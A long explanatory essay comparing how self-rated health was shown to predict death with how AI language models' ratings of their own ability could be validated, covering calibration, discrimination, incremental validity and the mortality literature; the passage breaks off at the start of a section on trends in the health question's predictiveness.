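# Can an AI system's rating of its own ability be validated the way self-rated health was?

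## What a self-rating is and how one is validated

Self-rated health is a person's answer to one general question about their health. The General Social Survey, a long-running survey of US adults, has asked it since 1980: "Would you say your own health, in general, is excellent, good, fair, or poor?" Many other surveys add a fifth option, "very good". The question doesn't mention any disease or period of time, and respondents decide for themselves what counts as health. Even so, people who answer "poor" have about twice the risk of death as people who answer "excellent". That is a strong result for a question that *The Increasing Predictive Validity of Self-Rated Health* (Schnittker and Bacak, 2014) describes as "seemingly superficial".

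The health question asks for a global self-rating, which is one overall judgement that a person or system gives of its own state or ability, not tied to a particular question or task. Someone could ask a large language model, a program that produces text after training on a great deal of it, "In general, how good are you at the tasks people give you: excellent, good, fair or poor?" A version that is easier to score would be "Out of 100 tasks people typically give you, how many would you complete correctly?" The model will answer either question fluently, but its answer may not carry any information about its performance. One way to test this, based on the history of the health question, is to collect the ratings first, measure the results later and compare the two.

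### What an AI system can be asked to rate

Researchers have put self-rating questions to AI systems about single tasks, about whole subject areas and about ability overall.

A self-rating on a single task is called item-level confidence, a stated probability that the system will succeed, or has succeeded, on that task. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) showed models 1,140 Python programming tasks and asked for a probability of success before any attempt. In *Beyond Confidence* (2026), Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues had 12 models answer a question and then rate their confidence from 1 to 10, along with effort, ability and four other qualities. A rating given after the attempt can draw on the finished answer, so it is more a check on past work than a forecast.

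*LADDER* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) asked models to estimate their accuracy in each of 20 subjects from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for AI systems. The models were given the subject names but no questions. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) asked models how often they would take some action in a given kind of situation, such as dropping a correct answer when a user objects to it. The wording was "Out of 100 situations like this, in how many would you ..."

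Psychologists measure people's confidence in their overall ability as general self-efficacy, which GESIS's *General Self-Efficacy Short Scale-3 (GSE-3)* (2021) describes as "global confidence in one's own competence". In *Simulated Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2025), Jackson, Jensen and colleagues gave ten models a ten-statement self-efficacy questionnaire written for people, with no task attached. The models rated statements such as "I can solve most problems if I invest the necessary effort" from 1 ("not at all true") to 4 ("exactly true"), so totals could range from 10 to 40. The lowest total was 10, for Qwen3-30B, and the highest was 31, for Grok 4.

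Only the overall rating matches the self-rated health question. Averaging a system's confidence on individual items across many tasks gives an overall forecast, but that forecast covers only those tasks, and the system never made a general judgement of its ability.

### Prediction

A rating's criterion is the outcome it is supposed to predict, and researchers have to measure that outcome independently of the rating. For self-rated health, the usual criterion is death, which official records capture regardless of how people rated their health. For an AI system, it might be the share of programming tasks on which its code passes automatic tests. Predictive validity is the degree to which a rating predicts a criterion measured later.

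Mortality studies usually express predictive validity as a hazard ratio. The hazard is the death rate at a given moment among people still alive, and the ratio compares that rate in two groups. A hazard ratio of 2 means that people in one group die at twice the rate of those in the other at any given age, not that they are twice as likely to die eventually. If a study treats the health answers as evenly spaced steps, the ratio applies to each step and compounds. A ratio of 1.26 per step would then come to about 2 over the three steps from "excellent" to "poor".

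Studies of AI self-ratings more often report a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. At 1, results rise in a straight line with ratings. At 0, the two have no straight-line relation, and below 0, higher ratings go with worse results.

A forecast counts only if the outcome was not used to make it. AI researchers therefore score predictions on held-out tasks, which were not used to form the rating or fit the predictor. Yin and colleagues gave 18 models their own accuracy figures and asked for the figures back. Every model copied them exactly, but this tested reading rather than prediction. In a separate analysis of six model set-ups, they used the first four questions in each subject to predict accuracy on the next four. This does test prediction, although four questions per subject is a small sample. The average accuracy across all subjects was the best predictor in three of the six set-ups,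 and the model's own unaided estimate was the best in none.

A rating can also predict well and still be useless, if it repeats what other measurements already show. Incremental validity is how much a rating improves a prediction that already uses those other measurements. Self-rated health has incremental validity. According to Schnittker and Bacak, its link with mortality persists after researchers adjust for diagnosed diseases, biomarkers and physical functioning. For an AI system, the other measurements would include its past test scores and the results of similar models. Blandfort and Pawar use a partial correlation to test how closely a model's self-description correlates with its behaviour after controlling for the average behaviour of other models. Bhattacharyya and colleagues use a narrower baseline, measuring how much a rating of effort or ability improves the prediction of failure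 over a rating of confidence alone.

### Repetition

Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result, whether or not that result is correct. For example, a bathroom scale that always reads five kilograms too high is reliable.

AI systems can be very reliable in this sense. When Jackson and colleagues gave their questionnaire three times under each of four conditions, 380 of 400 item scores were identical all three times. The scores did not match ability, but the study was a weak test of whether they could. All ten models answered every mathematics and common-sense question correctly, so there were no differences in performance on those tasks for the ratings to predict. The models differed only on the summarising task, which consisted of just three texts. Several models with low self-ratings did well on it, and some with high self-ratings did worse.

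*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with far more data. Contreras gave 25 models 300 statements about habits such as caution and wordiness, 30 times each, and compared the answers with human ratings of the models' replies. The self-descriptions were consistent but barely correlated with the ratings, so Contreras concludes that "internal reliability is not evidence of validity".

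The criterion also needs to be reliable. If human raters disagree about how cautious a model is, part of their average score is noise, which no self-rating can predict. Even a perfect self-rating could correlate with the criterion only up to the square root of the criterion's reliability. In Contreras's study, the reliability of the human ratings ranged from 0.31 to 0.62 depending on the trait, so the maximum correlation ranged from about 0.55 to 0.78.

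### Level and ranking

A rating can be right about how often a system succeeds but wrong about which tasks it succeeds at, or the reverse. Calibration concerns how often it succeeds. A well-calibrated system succeeds at about 70% of the tasks to which it gives a 70% chance of success. Barkan and colleagues use a simple check, subtracting the actual success rate from the average predicted rate. A positive result means the system is overconfident, as was every model they tested.

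Discrimination is the ability to rank successes above failures. Researchers often report it as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the share of all success-failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half. A system with seven successes and three failures has 21 such pairs. If the success had the higher confidence in 18 of them, the AUROC is 18/21, or 0.86. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

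A model's self-ratings can match its ability on average and still be wrong about many individual questions. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide, before answering, whether to attempt a question or pass it to a stronger system. One trained model chose to attempt 82.4% of a set of mathematics questions. It could solve 81.8% of the full set, counting a question as solvable if at least one of five attempts was correct. But only 79.0% of its individual decisions were right, compared with 81.8% if it had attempted every question.

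Self-rated health can be tested for discrimination but not for calibration, because an answer such as "fair" does not stand for any particular chance of dying. The same would hold for an AI system that rates itself "good", but not for one that answers "80%", because that figure can turn out to be wrong.

### Comparing tasks and comparing systems

Most of the evidence on AI self-ratings comes from within-system comparisons, which test whether one system performs better on the tasks or subjects where it rates itself higher. Self-rated health was validated by comparing different people, and those who call their health poor die sooner than those who call it excellent. To validate an AI self-rating the same way, researchers would need a between-system comparison showing that systems that rate themselves higher perform better than systems that rate themselves lower.

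An invented example shows how much the two comparisons can differ. Suppose systems A, B and C each take the same ten held-out tasks and state the same ten confidences beforehand: 98, 96, 92, 88, 84, 80, 74, 70, 62 and 56%. The average is 80%, and each system also answers "80%" when asked for a global self-rating. System A then succeeds on the nine tasks where its confidence was highest, system B on its top seven and system C on its top five.

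| System | Global self-rating | True accuracy | Rating minus accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 90% | −10 points | 1.0 |
| B | 80% | 70% | +10 points | 1.0 |
| C | 80% | 50% | +30 points | 1.0 |

Each system ranks its own tasks perfectly, so a user of system C could give it the five tasks it ranks highest and do the rest by hand. But the three systems' global ratings are identical, so they don't help anyone choose among the systems, even though A is nearly twice as accurate as C. Pooling all 30 confidences would hide this failure, because the AUROC would still be 0.94.

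The opposite pattern can also occur. If the three systems had rated themselves 90, 70 and 50% on every task, the correlation between rating and accuracy across systems would be 1. But each system's AUROC would be 0.5, and its ratings would not help a user decide which tasks to hand over to it.

*Latent Confidence Alignment for LLM Self-Assessment* (2026) reports that even models of similar ability differ significantly in how accurately they assess themselves.

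Ratings by subject raise the same difficulty on a smaller scale. A system that is right about 90% of the time in every subject can answer "90%" each time and seem well informed about its ability, though its answers would not reveal a weak subject if it had one. Yin and colleagues therefore report both the average gap between estimated and actual accuracy and the error that remains after they subtract the average from each set of figures, which leaves only the differences among subjects.

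Comparisons between systems are also harder, because they assume that an answer means roughly the same thing whoever gives it. This is not quite true even of people. *Using Anchoring Vignettes to Assess Group Differences in General Self-Rated Health* (Grol-Prokopczyk, Freese and Hauser, 2011) points to evidence that different groups use words such as "good" for different levels of health. Two equally able AI systems might likewise rate themselves differently because their developers trained them to describe themselves in a different tone.

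Small sample size is a further obstacle. Schnittker and Bacak's study used General Social Survey data linking 32,830 respondents to death records. A between-system comparison counts each system once, however many tasks it attempts, so Contreras's 25 models supply 25 data points. With that many points, a correlation must reach about 0.4 to be statistically significant by the usual test.

There are three main views of what AI self-ratings are worth. The first is that they can be validated as the health question was, by showing that they predict results. Barkan and colleagues give this view some support, finding that most models rank tasks better than chance. Blandfort and Pawar argue instead that a model's account of itself is mostly a generic description of AI assistants and contains little about that particular model. The third view, supported by the training experiments of Yang and colleagues,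 is that a self-rating is only as good as the training or performance records behind it. To test these views, we need to know whether systems that rate themselves higher perform better, and what a self-rating can establish when performance is itself hard to measure.

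## How self-rated health was shown to predict death

Surveys have asked people about their general health since the 1950s. The question was quick to ask and a polite way to start an interview, and researchers used the answers as a rough guide to the health of a population. It hardly mattered for this purpose whether each person's answer was accurate. To show that the question worked as a measurement, researchers had to follow respondents, find out who died, and show that the answers held information that other health measures lacked.

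Mossey and Shapiro (1982) drew other researchers to the question with *Self-rated health*. They tracked deaths up to 1977 in a random sample of 3,128 people aged 65 or over in the Canadian province of Manitoba, none living in institutions, who had rated their health in 1971. They also measured each person's "objective health status" from their medical conditions and use of health services. With objective health, age, sex, income, life satisfaction and urban or rural residence held constant, people who had called their health poor had 2.92 times the risk of dying in 1971–73 as people who had called it excellent, and 2.77 times in 1974–77.

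The later period matters because people who are close to death may well know it. If these people had accounted for the whole result, the difference should have faded after the first few years, but it hardly did. Poor self-rated health was also associated with a larger increase in the risk of death than poor objective health, low income or being male. However, a measure based on conditions and service use can miss how severe an illness is, so the self-ratings may have captured some of what it missed.

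Many health surveys already included the question, so other researchers could repeat the test by following up people who had answered it years before. In *Self-rated health and mortality* (1997), Idler and Benyamini reviewed 27 such studies, all of representative community samples. In nearly all of them, the rating still predicted death after the researchers had accounted for specific health problems and other known risks. The World Health Organization has recommended self-rated health as an indicator since 1996, according to *Features and impact of missing values in the association of self-rated health*.

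In a 2006 meta-analysis, DeSalvo and colleagues combined the results of 22 community cohorts to estimate the size of the effect. Compared with people who rated their health "excellent", the risk of death was 1.23 times as high for those who answered "good", 1.44 times for "fair" and 1.92 times for "poor" (95% confidence interval 1.64 to 2.25). The often-quoted twofold risk comes from this last figure. The result held when they kept only studies that had adjusted for other illnesses, physical functioning, cognition and depression. Wuorela, Lavonius and colleagues (2020) point out in *Self-rated health and objective health status as predictors of all-cause mortality* that follow-up in the pooled studies ran from 15 months to 25 years, and that the association was similar above and below five years.

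### Longer and larger studies

Most of the early studies covered older people over a fairly short period, and many merged the answers into two groups. Bopp, Braun and colleagues (2012), in *Health Risk or Resource?*, analysed each answer separately over three decades. They used census and death records to trace 8,251 people aged 16 or over who had taken part in a health programme in five Swiss towns in 1977–79. The records ran to the end of 2008, and about 2,400 people had died by then.

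The risk of death rose with almost every step down the scale. After adjustment for education, marital status, smoking, medical history, treatment, blood glucose and blood pressure, the hazard ratios for men were 1.07 for "good", 1.41 for "fair" and 1.61 for "poor", relative to "excellent". For women they were 1.22, 1.39 and 1.49. Only nine men and six women answered "very poor", too few to say much about that group. Bopp and colleagues also kept the people who answered "I don't know" instead of treating them as missing data. Men who gave that answer had a hazard ratio of 1.87, higher than that of men who answered "poor".

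The UK Biobank is a study of about half a million British volunteers. *5 year mortality predictors in 498,103 UK Biobank participants* (2015) compares how well 655 measurements, including self-rated health, predicted death among people aged 37 to 73, of whom 8,532 died over a median of 4.9 years. It uses the C-index, a version of AUROC for survival data, which is the share of pairs of people in which the one who died sooner also had the higher predicted risk. In men, self-rated health combined with age reached 0.74, the highest of any measurement. In women, the strongest predictor was a previous cancer diagnosis, at 0.73.

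The ranking changed when the researchers left out everyone with a major disease. Among the 355,043 people who remained, measures of smoking predicted death best. Part of the rating's predictive power in the full sample therefore seems to have come from ill people reporting that they were ill.

### Adjusting for objective health

Self-rated health still predicted death after researchers adjusted for the information in medical records, which suggests that the rating adds something those records lack. This finding, known as incremental validity, did the most for the question's scientific standing.

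Adjustment compares people who are alike on everything measured except the rating. Bopp and colleagues adjusted in stages, which shows where the association shrank. Among men, the hazard ratio for "poor" against "excellent" was 1.91 when adjusted for age alone. It fell to 1.90 after they added education and marital status, 1.78 after smoking, 1.65 after medical history and treatment, and 1.61 after blood glucose and blood pressure.

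Reinwarth, Wicke and colleagues (2023), in *Self-rated physical health predicts mortality in aging persons beyond objective health risks*, asked 14,993 Germans aged 35 to 74 to rate their physical and mental health in two questions that differed by one word. Over about 11 years, 1,249 of them died. Poor self-rated physical health had a hazard ratio of 1.94 after adjustment for age and sex. It still predicted death, with a ratio of 1.35, when the researchers also adjusted for body mass index, number of chronic diseases, smoking and socioeconomic status. For poor self-rated mental health, the ratio fell from 1.30 to 1.08, which is not distinguishable from no effect.

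Wuorela and colleagues studied 1,008 people in the Finnish city of Turku, all aged 70 at the start. They adjusted for physical functioning, measured by whether participants could walk 500 metres and whether they needed daily help, and for smoking, weight change and several other factors. After these adjustments, people who rated their health as poor still had 2.17 times the five-year death rate of everyone else.

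Biomarkers are a harder test, because they can reveal damage that nobody has diagnosed. In *Self-rated health, epigenetic ageing, and long-term mortality in older Australians*, Li, Hodge and colleagues (2024) used three epigenetic clocks, which estimate how fast a body is ageing from chemical marks on its DNA. They followed 1,059 people for an average of 13 years, during which 345 died. Adjusting for all three clocks lowered the hazard ratio for "fair" or "poor" health only from 2.02 to 1.79, so the clocks did not capture most of what the self-rating measured. GrimAge, the best of the clocks, did account for most of the risk linked to smoking. Adjusting for it lowered the hazard ratio for current smokers from 2.3 to 1.1, which isn't surprising because its designers had built a marker of smoking into it.

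Li and colleagues also cite a study by Kananen and colleagues that adjusted for chronic diseases and then for the ten biomarkers most closely associated with the rating. The table compares these results. Its last column gives the share of the excess risk (the hazard ratio minus 1) that adjustment removed.

| Study | Groups compared | Before | After | Measures added | Excess risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
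| Bopp and colleagues, men | Poor, excellent | 1.91 | 1.61 | Social factors, smoking, medical history, glucose, blood pressure | 33% |
| Bopp and colleagues, women | Poor, excellent | 1.89 | 1.49 | The same | 45% |
| Reinwarth and colleagues | Poor, good | 1.94 | 1.35 | Body mass index, chronic diseases, smoking, socioeconomic status | 63% |
| Li and colleagues | Fair or poor, excellent | 2.02 | 1.79 | Three epigenetic clocks | 23% |
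| Kananen and colleagues | Poor, good | 2.6 | 2.0 | Chronic diseases, ten biomarkers | 38% |

The studies used different scales and populations, so the exact percentages are not comparable, but the hazard ratio fell in every row and always stayed above 1. A critic could argue from this trend that the remainder would vanish with enough good measurements. No study can rule that out, since nobody can measure everything about a person's health. The practical claim is only that the question adds information to the measurements researchers and doctors actually have.

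A fall in the hazard ratio after adjustment is also ambiguous. A person who can no longer walk 500 metres may rate their health as poor for that reason. Adjusting for walking then removes part of what the rating correctly captured, a problem that Wuorela and colleagues raise about their own analysis. The adjusted ratio is the right one for deciding whether to ask the question when the other measurements are already available, while a ratio with fewer adjustments is better for judging how well the question predicts death on its own.

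Mutz and Lewis (2022), in *Cross-classification between self-rated health and health status*, sorted people by both self-rated health and medical history. Of the 373,761 UK Biobank participants they studied, 21,980 died over a median follow-up of almost 12 years. A life insurance underwriter had classified more than 500 illnesses by whether someone with them would probably qualify for standard cover, and Mutz and Lewis used this classification to divide participants into those with a favourable and those with an unfavourable medical history. The table gives hazard ratios, adjusted for social background and lifestyle, relative to people with a favourable history who rated their health as excellent.

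| Self-rated health | Favourable history | Unfavourable history |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 1.37 |
| Good | 1.16 | 1.73 |
| Fair | 1.59 | 2.72 |
| Poor | 2.17 | 5.24 |

Within each column, risk rises at every step. People with a favourable history who called their health poor died at a higher rate than people with an unfavourable history who called it excellent. The split into favourable and unfavourable histories is coarse, however. People with an unfavourable history who rated their health "poor" had 4.9 illnesses on average, so some of the steep rise in the right-hand column probably reflects the number or severity of people's illnesses. A finer medical measure would have caught some of that.

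Researchers still disagree about why the rating carries this extra information. Idler, Dore and Yarbrough (2025), in *Does Self-Rated Health Predict Both Avoidable and Unavoidable Causes of Mortality?*, describe the mechanism as "still unclear" after decades of work. The prediction can be valid without an explanation, but an explanation would help researchers judge whether other kinds of self-rating should also be predictive.

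### Physicians' ratings and disease scores

Adjusting for a list of diagnoses leaves out a doctor's judgement. A physician who has examined a patient can weigh the diagnoses against each other, notice how the patient moves, and rate the patient's overall health, as the patient does. The patient's rating would be redundant if the two always agreed, but they often differ. *Discordance between physician-rated health and an objective health measure* cites a study of middle-aged primary care patients in which the doctor and the patient disagreed in 32% of cases. It also cites work by DeSalvo and colleagues on adults aged 20 and over, who were more likely to die if they rated their own health worse than their physician did.

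The Zutphen Elderly Study, in the Netherlands, collected people's ratings of their own health and physicians' ratings of it in 1985. According to the Seven Countries Study's *Self-rated health, physician-rated health and mortality*, people's own ratings were strongly related to death after 5 and 15 years, and the physicians' ratings independently predicted death over 15 years. The self-ratings added information that the physicians' ratings did not provide. Self-ratings predicted death from cancer, while physicians' ratings predicted death from cardiovascular disease.

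In a study of 85-year-olds, physicians' and nurses' ratings of a person's health predicted death slightly better than the person's own. *Associations of Various Health-Ratings with Geriatric Giants, Mortality and Life Satisfaction* gives unadjusted hazard ratios for death of 1.5 for a poor to moderate self-rating, 1.6 for the same rating from a physician and 1.8 from a nurse. When the researchers adjusted for demographic factors and the "geriatric giants" (major disabling problems of old age such as immobility and incontinence), the ratios fell to 1.2, 1.3 and 1.5, and only the self-rating was no longer statistically significant. The adjusted ratios for the self-rating and the physician's rating differ very little, and their confidence intervals (1.0 to 1.5 and 1.0 to 1.6) are almost the same. The evidence for preferring the nurse's rating is stronger, but its interval also overlaps with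 the self-rating's.

*Self-rated health as a predictor of mortality and healthcare use* (Hansén, Lyth and colleagues, 2025) compared the self-rated health question with the Charlson Comorbidity Index, which adds up points for a patient's serious diagnoses. The participants were 355 Swedes aged 75 or over whose records put them among the 11% most likely to need hospital care. Within two years, 94 of them died.

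The index clearly separated the patients by risk. Compared with people who scored 0 or 1, the hazard ratio was 2.2 for scores of 2 or 3, 2.6 for 4 or 5, and 4.9 for anything higher. The self-rating distinguished risk only at the extremes. People who answered "excellent" or "very good" had a hazard ratio of 0.2 compared with those who answered "poor", about a fivefold difference and similar to the widest gap on the index. The ratio was 0.5 for "fair" and 0.6 for "good", so people who answered "good" did no better than those who answered "fair". Hansén and colleagues conclude that the rating had limited value for sorting these patients by risk.

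That conclusion fits their purpose, which was to plan care for frail people, but it is weaker as evidence against the question in general. Only 28 people were in the top group. Everyone in the study had been selected for being at high risk, which leaves less variation in health for any rating to detect. And because Hansén and colleagues analysed the rating and the index separately, their results can't show whether the rating would have added anything to the index.

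### Studies that found little or no association

*Self-Rated Health as a Predictor of Mortality in Older Adults* (Dramé, Cantegrit and Godaert, 2023) provides the most direct contrary evidence. It reviewed 26 studies of people aged 65 or over, and 6 of them found no association between self-rated health and death. This is a noticeably worse record than in 1997, when "nearly all" of 27 studies had found an association. Among the studies of people with no particular medical condition, 12 of 17 found one.

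Dramé and colleagues counted which studies reached statistical significance and did not pool the effect sizes. This treats a small study that could not have detected an effect the same as a large one that could have but found none. The samples ranged from 112 to 191,001 people. Two of the 26 studies followed the same 223 hospital patients, so they were not fully separate evidence. Six of the 26 did not reach significance, which is compatible with a real but moderate effect that some studies missed, but hard to reconcile with an effect so strong that any competent study would find it.

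The length of follow-up may explain some of the failures. Dramé and colleagues found an association in all seven studies of deaths within one to five years, but in only 12 of the 18 that went beyond five years. In the Turku study, the association weakened as the same people were followed for longer. Before adjustment, those who rated their health as poor had 7.89 times the death rate of those who rated it good over 5 years, 4.59 times over 10 years and 2.01 times over 27 years. The 5-year figure is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 2.88 to 21.61, because only about four people in the "good" group died in that time. The Swiss association lasted for 30 years, but in a sample that was much younger at the start of the study.

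In one large study the association nearly disappeared. Andreasson, Thern and Hemmingsson (2024), in *Self-rated health in late adolescence as a predictor for mortality*, used the records of Swedish men who had rated their health at 18 to 20, when they were conscripted in 1969–70. Of the 47,286 men still alive in 1997 and included in the analysis, about 6,000 had died by 2019. Compared with men who had answered "very good", the hazard ratio was 1.27 for "fair" and 1.25 for "poor" or "very poor". The effect was already small, although it lasted a long time for a single answer given in adolescence.

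Andreasson and colleagues then adjusted for socioeconomic position at about 40 and for what the army had recorded at call-up, including psychologists' assessments, smoking, risky drinking, fitness and blood pressure. The ratios dropped to 1.08, which was borderline statistically significant, and 0.94. Adjusting for socioeconomic position and the psychological factors alone lowered the second ratio from 1.25 to 1.01. Young men who called their health poor in 1969 were often anxious or already being treated for "nervous problems". The rating had predictive validity but little incremental validity, because someone who had the army's file would have learned almost nothing more from it.

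Wuorela and colleagues similarly concluded that in Turku the rating added nothing to a frailty index of 36 symptoms, disabilities, diagnoses and test results. Their evidence is weaker. They tested for an interaction, that is, whether the rating mattered more for frail people than for robust ones. A rating can matter equally for both and still improve the prediction, so the absence of an interaction doesn't show that the rating was redundant.

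### What a hazard ratio of 2 means for groups and for individuals

A doubled death rate sounds as though it ought to reveal a good deal about a person. How much it reveals depends on how common death is in the first place. Suppose that 90% of the people who call their health excellent are still alive after ten years, and that people who call it poor have a hazard ratio of 2 throughout. Statisticians call this constant ratio the proportional hazards assumption. Survival then follows a simple rule:

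survival in the "poor" group = (survival in the "excellent" group)^hazard ratio = 0.90² = 0.81

The rule holds because survival falls exponentially with the total hazard over time, so doubling the hazard at every moment doubles the exponent and squares the fraction who survive. If 90% of the "excellent" group survive, 81% of the "poor" group do, which means 10% and 19% die. Deaths don't quite double because people who die early are no longer at risk later. With the adjusted ratio of 1.35 from the German study, survival in the "poor" group would be about 87%.

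This is a large difference for a public health department. With 1,000 people in each group, it would expect 190 deaths in one and 100 in the other. Chance would typically change that gap of 90 by only about 16, so the department could reliably tell the two groups apart. With 25 people in each group, it would expect about five deaths in one and two or three in the other, and chance could easily hide or reverse the difference.

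Comparisons of a couple of dozen AI systems are closer to this smaller size. But researchers can measure a model's success rate far more precisely than one person's chance of dying, because a model can attempt thousands of tasks and a person dies only once.

The doubled death rate does little to predict what will happen to one patient. In this example, someone who rates their health as poor will probably be alive in ten years, as will someone who rates it excellent. A doctor who predicted death for everyone in the "poor" group would be wrong 81% of the time. *Sex and All-Cause Mortality in the US, 1999 to 2019* reports death rates for people in "fair" or "poor" health of 2,999 per 100,000 person-years for men and 2,487 for women. These are more than four times the rates for people in "excellent" health, but they amount to only about 3% and 2.5% a year.

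If the two groups in the example are the same size, the "poor" group accounts for 66% of deaths (19 of every 29) and 47% of survivors (81 of every 171). In pairs of one person who died and one who survived, the one who died has the worse rating 34% of the time and the same rating 49% of the time. Counting ties as half, this gives an AUROC of 0.59. Li and colleagues found nearly the same value in their Australian sample, where the rating alone had a C-index of 0.589. The match is partly luck, since they used four categories and a different period, but it shows that a hazard ratio of about 2 and a C-index not far above chance can describe the same data.

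The figures in other studies are much higher mostly because their models include age. In the Australian study, a model with only age, sex and country of birth had a C-index of 0.748, and adding the self-rating raised it to 0.756. In the German study, a model with age, sex and self-rated physical health had a C-index of 0.78. Replacing that rating with self-rated mental health left the C-index unchanged, although the hazard ratios were 1.94 for the physical rating and 1.30 for the mental one. The UK Biobank figure of 0.74 for men also comes from a model that includes age.

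In Turku, using the answer "poor" to predict death within five years would have identified 51% of the people who died and correctly ruled out 78% of those who survived. That means about 70 of the 261 people who answered "poor" died, so nearly three-quarters of the predictions of death would have been wrong. About 68 people who had rated their health as good or rather good also died. The frailty index did no better. It identified only 33% of the people who died, though it correctly ruled out 87% of the survivors.

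Combining the self-rated health question with others gives better forecasts. The UK Biobank researchers built a score from 13 questionnaire answers for men and 11 for women. When they tested it on participants from the Scottish centres, it reached 0.80 for men and 0.79 for women. Once age is in the model, adding any single measure tends to improve the forecast only slightly. GrimAge, which needs a blood sample and a laboratory, raised the Australian figure from 0.748 to 0.763, about twice the gain from one survey question.

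## Why the health question works and where it misleads

Evidence that self-rated health predicts death built up faster than explanations of why it does. Jylhä (2009), in *What is self-rated health and why does it predict mortality?*, proposed a model of how people arrive at their ratings. The model had to account for how age and culture affect the ratings, and for why the ratings still predict death in very different populations.

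### How people choose an answer

Jylhä separates the information people use from the context in which they weigh it. Chaparro, Hughes and colleagues (2019) divide the process into three steps in *Is the association between self-rated health and underlying biomarker levels modified*.

A person first decides what "health" means and which facts about their life are relevant. Most people think of their diagnoses and what they can and can't do, but symptoms and medication also count. People with no obvious health problems tend to think about their habits instead, such as whether they smoke.

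People vary a good deal in which facts they choose. Chaparro and colleagues describe a British survey from 1984–85 in which Blaxter asked adults to describe a healthy person they knew, and what it was like to be healthy themselves. Younger people mostly talked about physical fitness, which people over 60 favoured least. Older people more often talked about being able to do things, and men in manual jobs often defined health as being able to do hard work. People with a chronic illness were less likely than others to define health as not being ill, so they could call their health good despite the illness.

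The person then puts these facts in perspective by comparing their health with what it used to be, what they expect it to become, and the health of people like them. An 80-year-old who walks slowly may feel healthy because several friends can no longer walk at all. Mood and temperament also affect this judgement. Finally, the person picks the answer that fits best. Cultures differ in how readily people express very positive or very negative opinions, so the same judgement can lead to different answers.

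Errors can enter at each of these steps, so Jylhä also had to explain why the answers are as informative as they are. One suggestion is that people can feel sensations in their own bodies that nobody else can. Inflammation is the best-studied example. When levels of cytokines, the immune system's signalling proteins, are high, people can feel tired and unwell, lose their appetite and become low in mood. They may take this into account when they rate their health, even if no doctor has diagnosed anything. This would explain why the rating provides information that medical records don't.

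Huisman and Deeg (2010), in *A commentary on Marja Jylhä's "What is self-rated health"*, thought the model portrayed people as too rational. They argued that moods and outside influences with no logical bearing on health also affect the answer, and that people revise their view of their health throughout their lives instead of working it out when an interviewer asks. They also argued that the rating measures perceived health rather than true health.

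In *Self-rated health between psychology and biology*, Jylhä (2010) replied that the model describes the logical structure of the judgement, not the actual mental process, and that irrational influences belong to the context. This defence makes the model hard to test, because almost any influence on an answer can count as context. Jylhä also accepted that the ratings are perceptions but pointed out, more convincingly, that nobody can explain why they predict death without knowing how they relate to the state of the body.

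Schnittker and Bacak attribute an alternative explanation to Bopp and colleagues. People who feel positive about their health may also be better at looking after it and recovering from setbacks. In that case, the rating would predict death without being an accurate judgement of the body.

### Evidence that the rating reflects the body

Kananen, Enroth and colleagues (2021), in *Self-rated health in individuals with and without disease*, compared people's ratings with 150 biomarkers, substances measured in their blood or urine, across three European samples totalling about 15,000 people. After adjustment for age and gender, 57 of the biomarkers had a statistically significant link with the ratings, and worse levels almost always went with worse ratings. For 26 of them, the link remained after further adjustment for physical functioning and number of diseases.

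Chance is an unlikely explanation, because Kananen and colleagues counted a biomarker only if it reached significance in every sample that had measured it, and they used a much stricter threshold when only one sample had. However, the 57 biomarkers provide fewer than 57 separate pieces of evidence, because 21 of them measure cholesterol, triglycerides or the proteins that carry them, which are closely related.

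Kananen and colleagues suggest three ways the substances could affect a rating. Some are signs of diseases people already know they have. Others reflect habits, such as eating vegetables or smoking, that people consider when they judge their health. A substance might also cause a sensation that the person notices, and only this route depends on information nobody else has.

The best evidence for the sensation route is that C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, was linked to the ratings in all three samples, even after adjustment for disease and functioning. Kananen and colleagues describe the evidence for substances unrelated to inflammation as "almost non-existent". They had data on only six common types of disease and no direct measure of severity, so some of what looks like sensation may be what people knew about their illnesses and the researchers didn't.

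Self-ratings still predicted death among people who had none of the six diseases. The Finnish sample included 2,408 such people, and 193 of them died within 15 years. After adjustment for biomarkers, those who called their health poor had 2.3 times the death rate of those who called it good, with a confidence interval from 1.3 to 3.8.

Other findings raise doubts about how much people's private sensations contribute. Andreasson and colleagues cite a study of the cytokine interleukin-6. People with higher levels rated their health worse, but when a person's level changed over time, their rating did not change with it. If people were sensing inflammation and adjusting their answers, their ratings should have changed with their levels. Some other factor, such as an underlying illness, may affect both.

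A spouse's rating of a person's health also predicts death about as well as the person's own rating. *Spouse- versus Self-rated health as Predictors of Mortality* uses data on 673 American couples in which both partners rated the health of one of them. The AUROC was 0.73 for the self-rating and 0.75 for the spouse's rating, a difference well within chance. Using both ratings raised it to 0.77, significantly better than the self-rating alone, so the spouses' ratings added information that the self-ratings lacked. Spouses can't feel their partner's symptoms, but they can hear about them and watch how their partner copes, so private information about health may soon become available to others.

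Self-ratings also reflect mood. *Associations of Various Health-Ratings with Geriatric Giants, Mortality and Life Satisfaction* is the study of 85-year-olds in which a nurse's rating predicted death slightly better than the person's own. Participants with depressive symptoms rated their health 0.8 points lower on a four-point scale than other participants did, but the physicians and the nurse rated them only 0.4 points lower.

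The causes of death that self-rated health predicts suggest that mood is not the main reason the rating works. In *Self-Reported Health and Adult Mortality Risk*, Benjamins, Hummer and colleagues (2004) linked a large US health survey to death records and analysed each cause separately. The ratings were most strongly associated with deaths from diabetes, infections and respiratory disease, and moderately with deaths from heart disease, stroke and cancer. They had little or no association with deaths from accidents, homicide or suicide. The results for accidents and homicide are reassuring, because a person's present health gives little warning of either. If the ratings mainly reflected low mood, they should have predicted suicide well.

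### Why the rating became more predictive

Schnittker and Bacak asked whether Americans had become better or worse at rating their health. People were getting more information from doctors and the media, which could have made their ratings more accurate, but they were also learning to treat minor complaints as medical problems, which could have led healthier people to call their health poor. The study covered 23,307 people who answered the General Social Survey between 1980 and 2002, of whom 6,220 had died by 2008.

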